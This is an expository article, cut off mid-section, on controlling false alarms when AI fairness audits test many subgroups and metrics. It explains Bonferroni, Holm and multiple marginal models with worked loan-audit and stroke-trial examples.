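# Controlling false alarms when auditing AI models across many subgroups and metrics with multiple marginal models

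## False alarms when an audit tests many groups and metrics

An audit of an AI model measures its performance for different groups of people, usually on more than one metric, to find groups it serves badly. Auditors work from a sample of cases, so some groups will look badly served by chance alone. The more groups and metrics an audit covers, the more likely it is to produce at least one false alarm, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. Medical researchers have worked on this problem since the 1950s because clinical trials also measure many outcomes in many kinds of patient. Multiple marginal models, a method from those trials, fits a separate small model for each comparison and uses the correlations between the results to set one standard of evidence for all of them.

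### The audit as a table of hypotheses

The results of such an audit form a table with a row for each subgroup and a column for each metric, such as the false positive rate. A subgroup is a set of cases defined by attributes such as age or sex. Subgroups can overlap, so a woman under 25 belongs in the rows for women, under-25s and women under 25. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, attach a null hypothesis to each group, a statement that the auditor keeps unless the data give strong evidence against it. In one of their examples, the null hypothesis is that the group's false positive rate exceeds the average by no more than 5 percentage points. Those 5 points are the tolerance, the largest disparity the audit accepts. Rejecting the null hypothesis raises an alarm, and the alarm is false if the null hypothesis was true.

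Suppose a model flags loan applicants as likely to default. The audit data (held-out cases, with the model's outputs and the true outcomes) include 400 applicants under 25 who repaid their loans. The model flagged 100 of them, so their false positive rate is 25%. If the average is 15%, the observed excess is 10 points, 5 more than the tolerance.

Whether 5 points is a lot depends on the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically moves from one sample to the next. Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400), or about 2.17 points, if we treat the average as known. The estimated excess is therefore 2.3 standard errors above its null value of 5 points. If the group's true excess were exactly 5 points, a result at least this high would occur about 1% of the time. This probability, 0.010, is the p-value. An auditor who tests one cell at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.05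 or less. This happens when the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above its null value, so the critical value for this single test is 1.645.

### How often chance alone raises an alarm

Suppose every null hypothesis in the table is true, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *m* tests is 0.95^*m*, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^*m*. This is 5% for one test, 40% for 10 and 99.4% for 100, and 100 tests produce five false alarms on average. The US FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), uses the same arithmetic but gives 22% for ten outcomes, because it counts only errors in the drug's favour, each with a 2.5% chance.

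The real figure is lower than 40% for two reasons. The first is the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) prove in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* that, for their test, the chance of a false alarm reaches the nominal 5% only when a group's true disparity is exactly at the tolerance. If the disparity is below the tolerance, the chance shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The 40% figure therefore applies to ten groups that are all exactly at the tolerance, and an audit of ten groups with true disparities near zero would raise far fewer false alarms. An auditor who tests for exactly zero disparity doesn't get this reduction.

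The other is that real cells are not independent. When a small group lies entirely inside a larger one, the same people enter both estimates. If individual outcomes vary equally in both groups, the correlation between the two averages is the square root of the ratio of the group sizes, so 100 people inside a group of 400 give a correlation of 0.5. Metrics are also related, since one more false positive raises the false positive rate and lowers accuracy and precision (the share of flagged cases that truly have the outcome). Within one group, the false positive rate and the false negative rate are close to independent because the first uses only people without the outcome and the second only people with it. Even when groups have no members in common, their estimates become correlated if the auditor subtracts the same estimated average from each.

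When estimates are positively correlated, false alarms tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of seeing any. If the estimates for ten cells follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 40% to about 25%, still five times what the auditor intended. Tools that search for subgroups can also produce too many false alarms. *FairTree* (2026) presents a method for finding unfairly treated subgroups. In simulations with two groups, the method kept false positives near the nominal 5%, while one tuned setting of another tool, SliceLine, found real effects but had severely inflated false-positive rates.

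### Which error to limit

The family is the full set of hypotheses over which an error guarantee is meant to hold. The auditor chooses what to include in it, and that choice affects the risk of false alarms. An auditor who treats each of five independent metrics as its own family, with a 5% error rate for each, can have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm across the five. Testing every subgroup against every other also makes the family grow very fast. The toolbox *meval* (2025) avoids this by comparing each subgroup only with the people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it.

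The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in the family. A procedure controls it weakly if the limit holds when every null hypothesis is true, and strongly if the limit holds whichever null hypotheses are true. An audit needs strong control. Suppose an auditor first runs one overall test of the whole table at 5% and, if it rejects, flags every cell with a p-value of 0.05 or less. When the model treats all groups acceptably, the overall test rejects only 5% of the time, so the procedure has weak control. But if one of 100 groups has a huge disparity, the overall test rejects almost every time and no longer limits false alarms among the other 99. If the tests for those groups are independent and their disparities are exactly at the acceptable limit, the probability of at least one false alarm among them is 99%. The University of Chicago lecture notes *Multiple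 Testing* dismiss weak control as not particularly useful, which seems right for any audit that may find a real disparity.

A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, showed that it equals the familywise error rate when every null hypothesis is true and is otherwise no larger. Limiting it therefore guarantees control of the familywise rate only when every null hypothesis is true, which is called weak control, but it gives more power to detect real effects. In one of their examples, a treatment is compared across many subgroups with a separate recommendation for each, and a doctor might accept a small share of wrong recommendations.

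The choice of error rate for an audit depends on what follows from an alarm. Cherian and Candès limit the false discovery rate when they flag groups for possible harm and the familywise rate when they certify groups as adequately served, because they consider a false certificate more damaging than a false flag. Tang and colleagues give priority to preventing false alarms when an audit formally declares that a company has breached its tolerance, since a wrong declaration can be damaging. They accept more false alerts in early screening, where missing a disparity is the greater worry. The two teams disagree about how the result will be used, not about the statistics. The familywise rate, which is the rate that multiple marginal models control, is the better fit where one wrong finding against a named group or company would discredit the whole audit.

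### Bonferroni and Holm on four p-values

Suppose the loan audit has two rows and two columns, and the auditor has computed these p-values:

| Subgroup | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Born abroad | 0.015 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, three of the four cells raise an alarm at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and only the false positive rate of the under-25s still raises an alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the separate chances, and four chances of at most 0.0125 add up to at most 0.05. This holds whatever the correlations between the tests. The correction also gives strong control of the error, because the sum only gets smaller when fewer null hypotheses are true.

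Sture Holm's step-down version, from 1979, starts with the same threshold and then loosens it. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 4. As long as each p-value is no larger than its threshold, the auditor goes on to compare the second with 0.05 / 3, the third with 0.05 / 2 and the last with 0.05. The auditor stops at the first p-value above its threshold and raises no alarm for that cell or any later one.

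| Cell | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, false positives | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Alarm |
| Born abroad, false positives | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Alarm |
| Born abroad, false negatives | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | No alarm; stop |
| Under 25, false negatives | 0.20 | 0.0125 | – | Not tested |

Holm's version finds one more violation than Bonferroni with the same 5% limit on the familywise error rate. To see why the limit still holds, suppose the first false alarm comes at step *j*. The *j* − 1 alarms before it were correct, so at most *m* − *j* + 1 of the null hypotheses are true. Holm divides 0.05 by *m* − *j* + 1 at step *j*, so the p-value that triggered the false alarm is no larger than 0.05 divided by the number of true null hypotheses. By Bonferroni's argument, applied to the true null hypotheses alone, the chance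 that any of them has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure for the false discovery rate compares the sorted p-values with thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then flags that cell and every cell with a smaller p-value. Here it flags three cells. The choice of standard can also change the conclusion in real data. Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments, in which the p-value for reduced mortality was 0.0095. Their procedure supported the mortality claim, but Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 did not.

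No single threshold can do better than Bonferroni's if it has to work for every possible correlation. The *Multiple Testing* notes prove this with an example in which the range from 0 to 1 is cut into *m* equal slices and exactly one p-value lands in each, in random order. Two false alarms then never occur together, so their individual probabilities add up to the full 5%. When groups overlap, false alarms tend to coincide, which lowers the chance of getting at least one. For ten cells with all correlations at 0.5, Bonferroni's actual familywise error rate is about 3.6%, so a method that accounts for the correlations can use a looser threshold and still keep the rate within 5%.

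Hothorn, Bretz and Westfall (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference in General Parametric Models*, use the estimated correlations to set one critical value for the whole family of tests. When every null hypothesis is true, the largest standardised estimate in the family (the maximum statistic) exceeds this value only 5% of the time. In the ten-cell example, the shared critical value is 2.45 standard errors, compared with 2.58 for Bonferroni.

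The shared critical value also gives simultaneous confidence intervals, which all contain their true values at once with a stated probability such as 95%. For the under-25s, a lower bound that ignores the other cells is 10 − 1.645 × 2.17, or 6.4 points, which is above the tolerance. In a family of ten cells, the bound drops to 4.4 points with Bonferroni and 4.7 when the calculation accounts for the correlations. Both are below the tolerance, so the alarm disappears. An auditor who wants to report the size of each disparity therefore has a reason to prefer one shared critical value. Stepwise tests such as Holm's detect more, but make such intervals harder to obtain.

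### What is random, and what has to stay fixed

In an audit, all these probabilities normally describe how results would vary across different samples of cases. Cherian and Candès treat the model as fixed and the held-out cases as independent draws from one population. A 5% familywise error rate therefore means that if the same model were audited many times on fresh samples, at most about one audit in twenty would produce any false alarms. The guarantee does not cover the next version of the model, and it is approximate because these methods rely on large samples.

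An auditor using a benchmark has to decide whether to treat its questions as a sample. According to ExecutiveGov, US standards institute NIST's AI 800-3 (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which describes performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which describes performance on a wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about which questions were drawn matters only for generalised accuracy.

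Corrections for multiple testing also don't remove bias caused by an unrepresentative sample; they only widen the intervals around the biased estimates. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparisons across subgroups may be invalid when selection bias has shaped the data, unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the bias arose.

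The list of hypotheses has to stay fixed too. Holm's procedure orders the tests by their results, but the four cells were on the list from the start. If the auditor had looked through 100 cells and written up the four smallest p-values, the correct first threshold would have been 0.0005, and none of the four would have passed. The FDA therefore asks drug companies to specify every outcome, time point, patient population and analysis before they look at the data. AI evaluators, by contrast, often let earlier results on the same data influence what they test next, a practice called adaptive evaluation.

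The cases that follow address how much an auditor gains by using the correlations instead of Bonferroni or Holm, and what the auditor must fix in advance for the guarantee to hold.

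## The AVERROES stroke trial: how multiple marginal models work

AVERROES was a randomised trial of two drugs for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. About half the patients took aspirin and the rest took apixaban, a newer drug that reduces clotting. *Model-based simultaneous inference for multiple subgroups and multiple endpoints* (Vogel, Schaarschmidt and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses the trial's stroke counts to demonstrate multiple marginal models. Like the results of an audit, the counts form a table with groups of people in the rows and outcomes in the columns.

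| Patients | Drug | Number | Ischaemic stroke | Haemorrhagic stroke | Any stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Apixaban | 2,807 | 43 | 6 | 49 |
| All | Aspirin | 2,789 | 97 | 9 | 105 |
| Earlier stroke | Apixaban | 390 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Earlier stroke | Aspirin | 374 | 27 | 4 | 30 |
| No earlier stroke | Apixaban | 2,417 | 34 | 5 | 39 |
| No earlier stroke | Aspirin | 2,415 | 70 | 5 | 75 |

A blocked blood vessel causes an ischaemic stroke, and a bleed causes a haemorrhagic one. The ischaemic column also includes strokes of unspecified type, and "earlier stroke" includes transient ischaemic attacks, brief blockages whose symptoms pass. Three groups and three endpoints (the trial term for metrics) give a family of nine comparisons. The comparisons overlap across both groups and endpoints, because a patient with an earlier stroke also counts among all patients, and an ischaemic stroke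 also counts as a stroke of any kind.

Each comparison is an odds ratio, the odds of a stroke on aspirin divided by the odds on apixaban. Among patients with an earlier stroke, 27 of those on aspirin had an ischaemic stroke and 347 did not, compared with 9 and 381 on apixaban. The odds ratio is (27/347) / (9/381), or 3.29. The null hypothesis is that the true ratio is no higher than 1, meaning that apixaban is no better than aspirin. Vogel and colleagues fitted nine logistic regressions, one per comparison, with the drug as the only predictor. Each model estimates the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, which is 1.19 in this example and would be 0 if the two drugs worked equally well.

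### Separate models with joint correlations

The shared critical value of Hothorn and colleagues applies to hypotheses about the parameters of one fitted model, which supplies the correlations between the estimates. The model can be a linear or logistic regression, a survival model or one of several other types. This approach is awkward for AVERROES because one model would have to describe three outcomes, one of which includes the other two, in nested groups.

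Pipper, Ritz and Bisgaard (2012), in *A versatile method for confirmatory evaluation of the effects of a covariate*, removed the need for that model. The analyst fits a separate model for each comparison and works out the correlations from the individual cases. Statisticians call these models marginal because each describes one outcome on its own. The models don't have to be of the same type. Pallmann, Ritz and Hothorn (2018) point out in *Simultaneous small-sample comparisons in longitudinal or multi-endpoint trials using multiple marginal models* that they can use different covariates and different kinds of outcome, so one family could include a logistic model for stroke and a linear model for blood pressure.

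### What one patient contributes

The method relies on a general property of fitted models. In a large sample, the error in an estimate is close to a sum with one term per case:

β̂ⱼ − βⱼ ≈ d₁ⱼ + d₂ⱼ + … + dₙⱼ

Here β̂ⱼ is the estimate from model *j*, βⱼ is the true value, and dᵢⱼ is the score contribution of case *i*, the amount by which that case moves the estimate. To compute dᵢⱼ, the analyst takes the derivative of the case's log-likelihood at the fitted values (its score) and divides it by the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the whole sample's log-likelihood peaks. If the model has several parameters, the information is a matrix, and the analyst instead multiplies the case's scores by the row of the inverse matrix for the parameter of interest.

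For a logistic regression with one yes-or-no predictor, the contributions are simple fractions. These are the ones for ischaemic stroke in two of the groups:

| Patient | Contribution to the estimate for patients with an earlier stroke | Contribution to the estimate for all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, had a stroke | +1/27 | +1/97 |
| Aspirin, no stroke | −1/347 | −1/2,692 |
| Apixaban, had a stroke | −1/9 | −1/43 |
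| Apixaban, no stroke | +1/381 | +1/2,764 |

A patient without an earlier stroke contributes zero to the first estimate. One more stroke on apixaban would lower that estimate three times as much as one more on aspirin would raise it, because the estimate includes only nine strokes on apixaban.

The variance of an estimate is the sum of the patients' squared contributions to it. For patients with an earlier stroke, this is 1/27 + 1/347 + 1/9 + 1/381 = 0.154, and its square root, 0.392, is the standard error. The same calculation for all patients gives a standard error of 0.185. The covariance of the two estimates is the sum, over all patients, of the product of each patient's two contributions. This sum is 0.0343, of which 27 × (1/27) × (1/97), or 1/97, comes from the 27 aspirin patients in the overlap who had a stroke. The correlation is then 0.0343 / (0.392 × 0.185), or 0.47.

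The estimates for ischaemic stroke and any stroke among all patients are also strongly correlated, at about 0.94, because nearly every stroke in the trial was ischaemic. The estimates for ischaemic and haemorrhagic stroke have a correlation close to zero. Because of the strong correlations, the nine comparisons give considerably fewer than nine separate chances for a false alarm.

The arithmetic is just as easy in an audit. In the loan example, the model flagged 100 of the 400 applicants under 25 who repaid. Each flagged applicant contributes (1 − 0.25)/400, or +0.19 percentage points, to the estimated false positive rate, and each of the others contributes −0.06 points. The squares of these contributions add up to the square of the 2.17-point standard error. If the auditor subtracts an estimated average from every rate, each applicant's contribution to that average is also subtracted from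 their contribution to the rate, so the covariances include the resulting correlation without further modelling.

### The algorithm

With *n* cases and *m* comparisons, the whole procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the list of comparisons and fit one model to each, which gives the estimates β̂₁ to β̂ₘ.
2. Compute dᵢⱼ for every case and every model, with zero where a model does not use the case. Stack the results in a table with *n* rows and *m* columns.
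3. Estimate the covariance of each pair of estimates as Vⱼₖ = Σᵢ dᵢⱼdᵢₖ.
4. Convert the covariances to correlations, Rⱼₖ = Vⱼₖ / √(VⱼⱼVₖₖ).
5. Find the critical value *c* for which P(max(Z₁, …, Zₘ) ≥ *c*) = α, where the Z's follow a multivariate normal distribution with means of zero, variances of one and correlations R. For two-sided intervals, use the largest absolute value instead.
6. Report the lower bound β̂ⱼ − *c*√Vⱼⱼ for every comparison, and raise an alarm wherever it lies above the null value.

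An analyst can do step 5 by simulation, drawing 10,000 or more sets of *m* correlated normal values, keeping the largest value in each set, and taking the 95th percentile of those maxima as *c*. The R package multcomp, which Hothorn and colleagues maintain, has a function, mmm, for the correlations and computes *c* by numerical integration. Its default routine also uses random numbers, so an auditor who wants others to reproduce the intervals exactly has to publish the random seed. According to the package's manual, each row must refer to the same case in every model. Deleting the cases outside a subgroup before fitting its model will misalign the rows. Marking their outcomes as missing keeps the rows aligned, and the package then gives those cases contributions of zero.

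Pipper and colleagues proved that the method controls the familywise error rate as the sample grows. Each case supplies one row of contributions. The numbers within a row may be strongly related, but the rows of different cases are independent. The vector of estimates is therefore close to a sum of independent vectors, which is approximately normal by the multivariate central limit theorem. The covariances from step 3 approach the true ones, so the largest standardised error in the family exceeds *c* with a probability close to α. A false alarm requires a true null hypothesis to have an error above *c*. The largest error among the true null hypotheses cannot be greater than the largest in the whole family, so the probability of any false alarm is at most about α whichever null hypotheses are true. This property is called strong control.

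The argument holds only if the cases are independent. *Simultaneous inference for multiple marginal generalized estimating equation models* (Ristl, Hothorn and colleagues, 2019) describes marginal models that allow for dependence between observations from the same person.

### Why the critical value lies below Bonferroni's

If one particular Z exceeds *c*, the maximum does too. With Bonferroni's sum of separate chances as the upper limit, this gives

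P(Z₁ ≥ *c*) ≤ P(max(Z₁, …, Zₘ) ≥ *c*) ≤ *m* × P(Z₁ ≥ *c*).

Step 5 sets the middle term to 0.05. The left side then means that *c* must be at least 1.645, the value for a single test, and the right side means that it can be at most 2.54, the Bonferroni value for nine comparisons. The value of *c* would be 1.645 if all nine estimates were perfectly correlated and 2.53 if they were independent, so any noticeable reduction from the Bonferroni value comes from positive correlation.

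The published bounds for AVERROES imply a *c* of about 2.35. Between five and six independent tests would need the same value.

| Patients | Endpoint | Odds ratio | Unadjusted bound | Bonferroni bound | Multiple marginal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Ischaemic | 2.32 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| All | Haemorrhagic | 1.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| All | Any stroke | 2.22 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
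| Earlier stroke | Ischaemic | 3.29 | 1.73 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Earlier stroke | Haemorrhagic | 4.21 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Earlier stroke | Any stroke | 3.43 | 1.86 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| No earlier stroke | Ischaemic | 2.09 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| No earlier stroke | Haemorrhagic | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| No earlier stroke | Any stroke | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.18 | 1.22 |

(Two of the odds ratios for any stroke don't quite match the counts. The 3.43 fits 31 strokes on aspirin among patients with an earlier stroke, not 30, as if the analysis had counted one patient with both kinds of stroke twice. The 2.22 for all patients has the same discrepancy.)

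All three methods support the same six conclusions. Apixaban lowered the risk of ischaemic stroke and of any stroke in every group, and none of the methods shows an effect on haemorrhagic stroke, where the smallest unadjusted p-value is 0.10. If the only question is whether apixaban beats aspirin, using the correlations did not change the answer.

Multiple marginal models gave tighter bounds than Bonferroni. For ischaemic stroke in patients with an earlier stroke, the lower bound rises from 1.22 with Bonferroni to 1.31, and the adjusted p-value falls from 0.0106 to 0.0077. On the logarithmic scale, the distance from the estimate to its bound is about 7% shorter. Bonferroni would need about 17% more patients to match it.

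This can matter to an audit with a tolerance. If the trial had asked whether the odds ratio exceeds 1.25, the method would raise alarms for ischaemic stroke in both subgroups, where its bounds are 1.31 and 1.27. Bonferroni would miss both, because its bound is 1.22 in each subgroup. Holm's procedure would also raise the two alarms, because three stronger results come before them and loosen its threshold. An auditor who only wants a list of alarms should therefore compare the method with Holm, which is more powerful than Bonferroni and needs no correlations. Stepwise procedures that use the correlations share Holm's difficulty with intervals. *Simultaneous inference procedures for the comparison of multiple characteristics* notes that the confidence regions matching such tests are typically complex in shape and hard to interpret.

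### Predicting the correlations from group sizes

For overlapping groups, an auditor can often estimate the correlations before seeing any outcomes. Suppose outcomes have the same distribution in both groups and each estimate is an average. A member's contribution is then that person's deviation from the mean divided by the size of the group. Only shared members have non-zero contributions to both averages, so the covariance is proportional to Nⱼₖ/(NⱼNₖ), where Nⱼₖ is the number of shared cases and Nⱼ and Nₖ are the group sizes. Dividing by the two standard errors, which are proportional to 1/√Nⱼ and 1/√Nₖ, gives

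correlation = Nⱼₖ / √(NⱼNₖ),

the number of shared cases over the geometric mean of the group sizes. For a group of 100 inside a group of 400, the formula gives 100/√(100 × 400), or 0.5 as before. Two groups of 400 and 500 people with 200 in common have a correlation of 0.45. For a metric such as the false positive rate, the numbers to use are those of the cases that enter the metric, here the people without the outcome.

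In *ATHOS*, Wang (2026) applies the formula to ACTG 175, an HIV trial. Eleven baseline variables with two levels each, and all the pairs of levels from different variables, yield 221 groups after the small ones are removed. Their correlations average 0.27. At a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the shared critical value is 3.48, about what 100 independent tests would need, while Holm's procedure starts at 3.69. The calculation uses only the patients' baseline characteristics, and Wang suggests that trial teams use it for planning, before they learn who received which treatment. An auditor could use it in the same way to see how much another twenty subgroups would raise the critical value.

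This formula can't replace the score contributions, because outcomes often differ between groups. In AVERROES, 764 of the 5,596 patients had an earlier stroke, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.37 between their result and the result for all patients, but the estimated correlation for ischaemic stroke is 0.47. Patients with an earlier stroke had ischaemic strokes about twice as often as the others (4.7% against 2.2%), so their weight in the overall result was greater than their share of the patients.

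### How often the method errs in simulated trials

Vogel and colleagues also simulated trials of a treatment with no effect, so every alarm was false. They created 10,000 datasets for each setting, with two equal treatment arms and a continuous outcome. They split the patients in two overlapping ways, each time into a targeted subgroup, which held 50% to 80% of the patients, and the remaining patients. The family of tests covered the treatment effect in all patients and in the subgroups, and the method was designed to raise a false alarm in 5% of datasets.

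| Method | 50 patients in total | 1,000 patients in total |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 16.9–17.5% | 16.3–17.1% |
| Bonferroni | 3.9–4.4% | 3.7–3.9% |
| Multiple marginal models, normal distribution | 7.8–10.0% | 4.8–5.2% |
| Multiple marginal models, t distribution, each comparison's own degrees of freedom | 5.2–6.0% | 4.8–5.1% |
| Multiple marginal models, t distribution, smallest degrees of freedom | 3.3–4.8% | 4.7–5.1% |

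With 1,000 patients, all three versions of the method have error rates close to the permitted 5%, while Bonferroni's is about a quarter below that limit. With 50 patients, the normal version fails to control the error rate, which reaches 10% when the complementary subgroup holds only a fifth of the patients, about five in each arm. The normal distribution treats the standard errors as known, but the analyst has to estimate them from the same few patients. If a standard error is too small by chance, the standardised estimate is too large.

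The t distribution has heavier tails to allow for this. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which for a simple linear model is the number of cases minus the number of treatment groups. Pallmann and colleagues proposed replacing the multivariate normal distribution with a multivariate t distribution and, to be safe, using the smallest degrees of freedom of any model in the family. Using each comparison's own degrees of freedom instead wastes less of the permitted error. Vogel and colleagues write that this version keeps the error rate below 5% with 50 patients, but their figures are slightly above 5% for every subgroup size they tried. The highest, 6.0%, is too far above 5% to be simulation noise with 10,000 datasets. They recommend this version for samples of fewer than 500, and the small excess seems tolerable compared with the normal version's.

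The multcomp function uses the normal distribution unless the analyst specifies the degrees of freedom, so an auditor with small groups gets the worst of the three versions by default. Most audit metrics count yes-or-no outcomes, for which the t distribution has less theoretical support. *Simultaneous Inference of Multiple Binary Endpoints in Biomedical Research* (Budig, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compares the method with resampling for small samples of such outcomes.

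Bonferroni is more conservative when endpoints are correlated. With two endpoints correlated at 0.8, 1,000 patients, and a family limited to all patients and the targeted subgroup, Bonferroni's error rate was between 2.7% and 3.4%, compared with 4.7–5.0% for the normal version of the method. The paper prints identical figures for the larger family that includes the complementary subgroup, presumably by mistake, so we can't tell from them how conservative Bonferroni is there.

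The unused error reduces power, which Vogel and colleagues measured as the chance of finding at least one real effect. With 50 patients and one endpoint, the t version with separate degrees of freedom gained 5.5% over Bonferroni when outcomes varied most. With two endpoints correlated at 0.8, the gain was about 8.5%. The differences were largest in small samples, so the gain should be smaller in a large audit that looks for large disparities.

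Multiple marginal models have no advantage in power where a single joint model is available. For subgroups that don't overlap, Vogel and colleagues also tried a joint model with one mean for each combination of treatment and subgroup, whose correlations follow from the group sizes. It controlled the error rate even with 20 patients and had slightly more power than multiple marginal models. But it can't handle two overlapping ways of dividing the patients, and an audit by sex, age and birthplace has at least three.

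### Choosing what to report after seeing the results

Simultaneous confidence intervals remain valid even if the reader chooses which one to read after seeing the results, while ordinary intervals require choosing in advance. If all nine lower bounds hold at once with 95% probability, then whichever one the reader picks holds with at least 95% probability. Someone could look through the AVERROES results, notice that patients with an earlier stroke seem to benefit most, and write only about them. The simultaneous bound of 1.43 for any stroke in that group would still be valid, but the unadjusted bound of 1.86 would not, because the writer chose the group for its results.

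Wang makes the same point about the 221 HIV subgroups. A researcher may report any confirmed member of the family, including the one with the largest estimate, without further adjustment. However, the procedure does not correct the estimate for selection, and the largest of many estimates tends to be too high. The largest odds ratio in AVERROES is 4.21, for haemorrhagic stroke in patients with an earlier stroke. It is based on five strokes, and its lower bound is 0.30. An audit that leads with its worst group should therefore report that group's lower bound before its estimate.

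This freedom applies only within the family of nine comparisons used to calculate the critical value of 2.35. That value does not cover a tenth comparison that someone adds because the nine suggested a pattern by age. In AVERROES, the trial team had planned the split by earlier stroke, but Vogel and colleagues selected the three endpoints from results that were already published. Their analysis shows how the method works, but the 5% guarantee would strictly apply only if someone had fixed the nine comparisons before seeing the results.

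Each comparison in the family also makes the others harder to confirm. The three comparisons of haemorrhagic stroke had little chance of detecting a difference, because there were only 15 such strokes in the trial. If the analysts had left them out in advance, Bonferroni's critical value for the remaining six would have been 2.39, almost as low as the 2.35 obtained for all nine by accounting for correlations. An auditor can often tell from the group sizes alone which cells have too little data to detect a difference, and dropping them before looking at the results may help as much as a better correction.

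Covariates included only for adjustment do not count towards the family. Zivich, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons*, explain that the covariances should include the uncertainty in the parameters for these covariates, but the critical value should cover only the parameters of interest. They also warn that the intervals do not account for model selection outside the estimation, such as when an analyst tries several sets of covariates and keeps the one that fits best.

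### Intervals, ellipsoids and very long lists

Zivich and colleagues use data on 1,571 people from the HIV trial that Wang analysed. They estimate how treatment with two drugs rather than one affects the counts of two kinds of immune cell after 20 weeks. Two drugs raised the CD4 count by 51.3 and the CD8 count by 6.7 compared with one. Their intervals are two-sided, so the critical value without adjustment is 1.96. Bonferroni raises it to 2.24, and the maximum statistic gives 2.23. The correlation between the two estimates is only 0.23, so accounting for it lowers the critical value only slightly below Bonferroni's.

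On a graph with one effect on each axis, a pair of intervals forms a rectangle. A confidence ellipse is another region that contains both true values with 95% probability. Its area is about 8% smaller here because it leaves out the corners, where both estimates would be far off at once. But it gives a wider range for each effect on its own, extending 2.45 standard errors to each side of the estimate along either axis, compared with 2.23 for the rectangle. The gap widens with the number of comparisons. For nine, the ellipsoid would extend 4.11 standard errors, compared with 2.77 for Bonferroni's two-sided intervals.

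An ellipsoid corresponds to a test of whether all the effects could be zero together, but auditors need to know which groups are affected. Ellipsoids are also hard to publish. Zivich and colleagues fit a model with four coefficients, whose ellipsoid would take six plots to show, and they prefer intervals whenever there are more than two parameters. In that model, the box formed by the four Bonferroni intervals has 1.4 times the volume of the box formed by intervals that account for the correlations.

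The correlations matter most when a list is long because it divides a continuous quantity into many pieces. Zivich and colleagues plot how the treatment effect varies with a patient's CD4 count at the start of the trial, and compute a band around the curve at evenly spaced points. Bonferroni's critical value is 3.29 with 50 points and 4.06 with 1,000, although the data and the curve are the same. The critical value from the maximum statistic is about 2.80 in both cases. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have almost the same error, so the additional points hardly affect the maximum.

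An auditor faces the same problem when plotting a false positive rate against age or the score threshold for flagging a case. A Bonferroni correction would widen the confidence band as the plot includes more points, while a band based on the correlations between points avoids this penalty.

### Rothman's objection to adjustment

Some researchers reject all of these corrections. In 1990, in the first issue of *Epidemiology*, Kenneth Rothman argued that multiple comparisons need no adjustment. As Zivich and colleagues summarise his argument, adjustment guards against errors under a universal null hypothesis, which holds that none of the relationships in a study is real. Researchers rarely have reason to take that hypothesis seriously, and those who protect themselves against it will miss more real effects.

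Zivich and colleagues agree that the universal null hypothesis may be of little use in epidemiology, but their concern is estimation. Even if no one tests anything, readers take several 95% intervals presented together as a joint statement about where the true values lie. That statement is correct less than 95% of the time, so the paper presenting them understates its uncertainty. Zivich and colleagues would choose intervals based on the scientific question, with ordinary intervals for a question about one parameter and simultaneous intervals for a question about several. This also answers the complaint that the choice of which comparisons to correct for is arbitrary. They mention hierarchical models as an alternative, because these estimate all the effects together and may be more precise, since each estimate draws on the others.

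Rothman's premise is weaker against a method with strong control, because the method's guarantee does not depend on the universal null hypothesis. That guarantee holds just as well when half the groups in an audit are badly served. The adjustment does reduce power, though. For ischaemic stroke in patients with an earlier stroke, it lowers the bound from 1.73 to 1.31, and a weaker effect would have gone undetected. An auditor who will check every alarm on fresh data can reasonably skip the adjustment. The case for adjusting is stronger in a published audit, because readers will scan the table for the worst cell, where an unadjusted interval is most likely to mislead them.

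## Trials with overlapping patient groups: when the adjustment fails although the hypotheses are fixed

An auditor who fixes every comparison in advance can still raise too many false alarms. The shared critical value depends on how much the estimates vary by chance and how strongly they are correlated, and getting either wrong can push the false alarm rate above the intended limit. Recent work on clinical trials with overlapping patient groups shows how this happens.

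### Effects that cancel out

*Family-Wise Error Rate Control in Clinical Trials with Overlapping Populations* (Luschei and Brannath, 2025) describes a treatment that helps some patients and harms others.

| Subpopulation | Share of all patients | Effect of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | +4 |
| C | 2/3 | −1 |

The trial tests the treatment in all patients and in groups B and C combined. The average effect is zero in both tests because opposite effects cancel (4 × 1/6 = 1 × 2/3). Both null hypotheses (that the treatment has no average benefit) are therefore true, and the trial permits a 2.5% chance of rejecting either.

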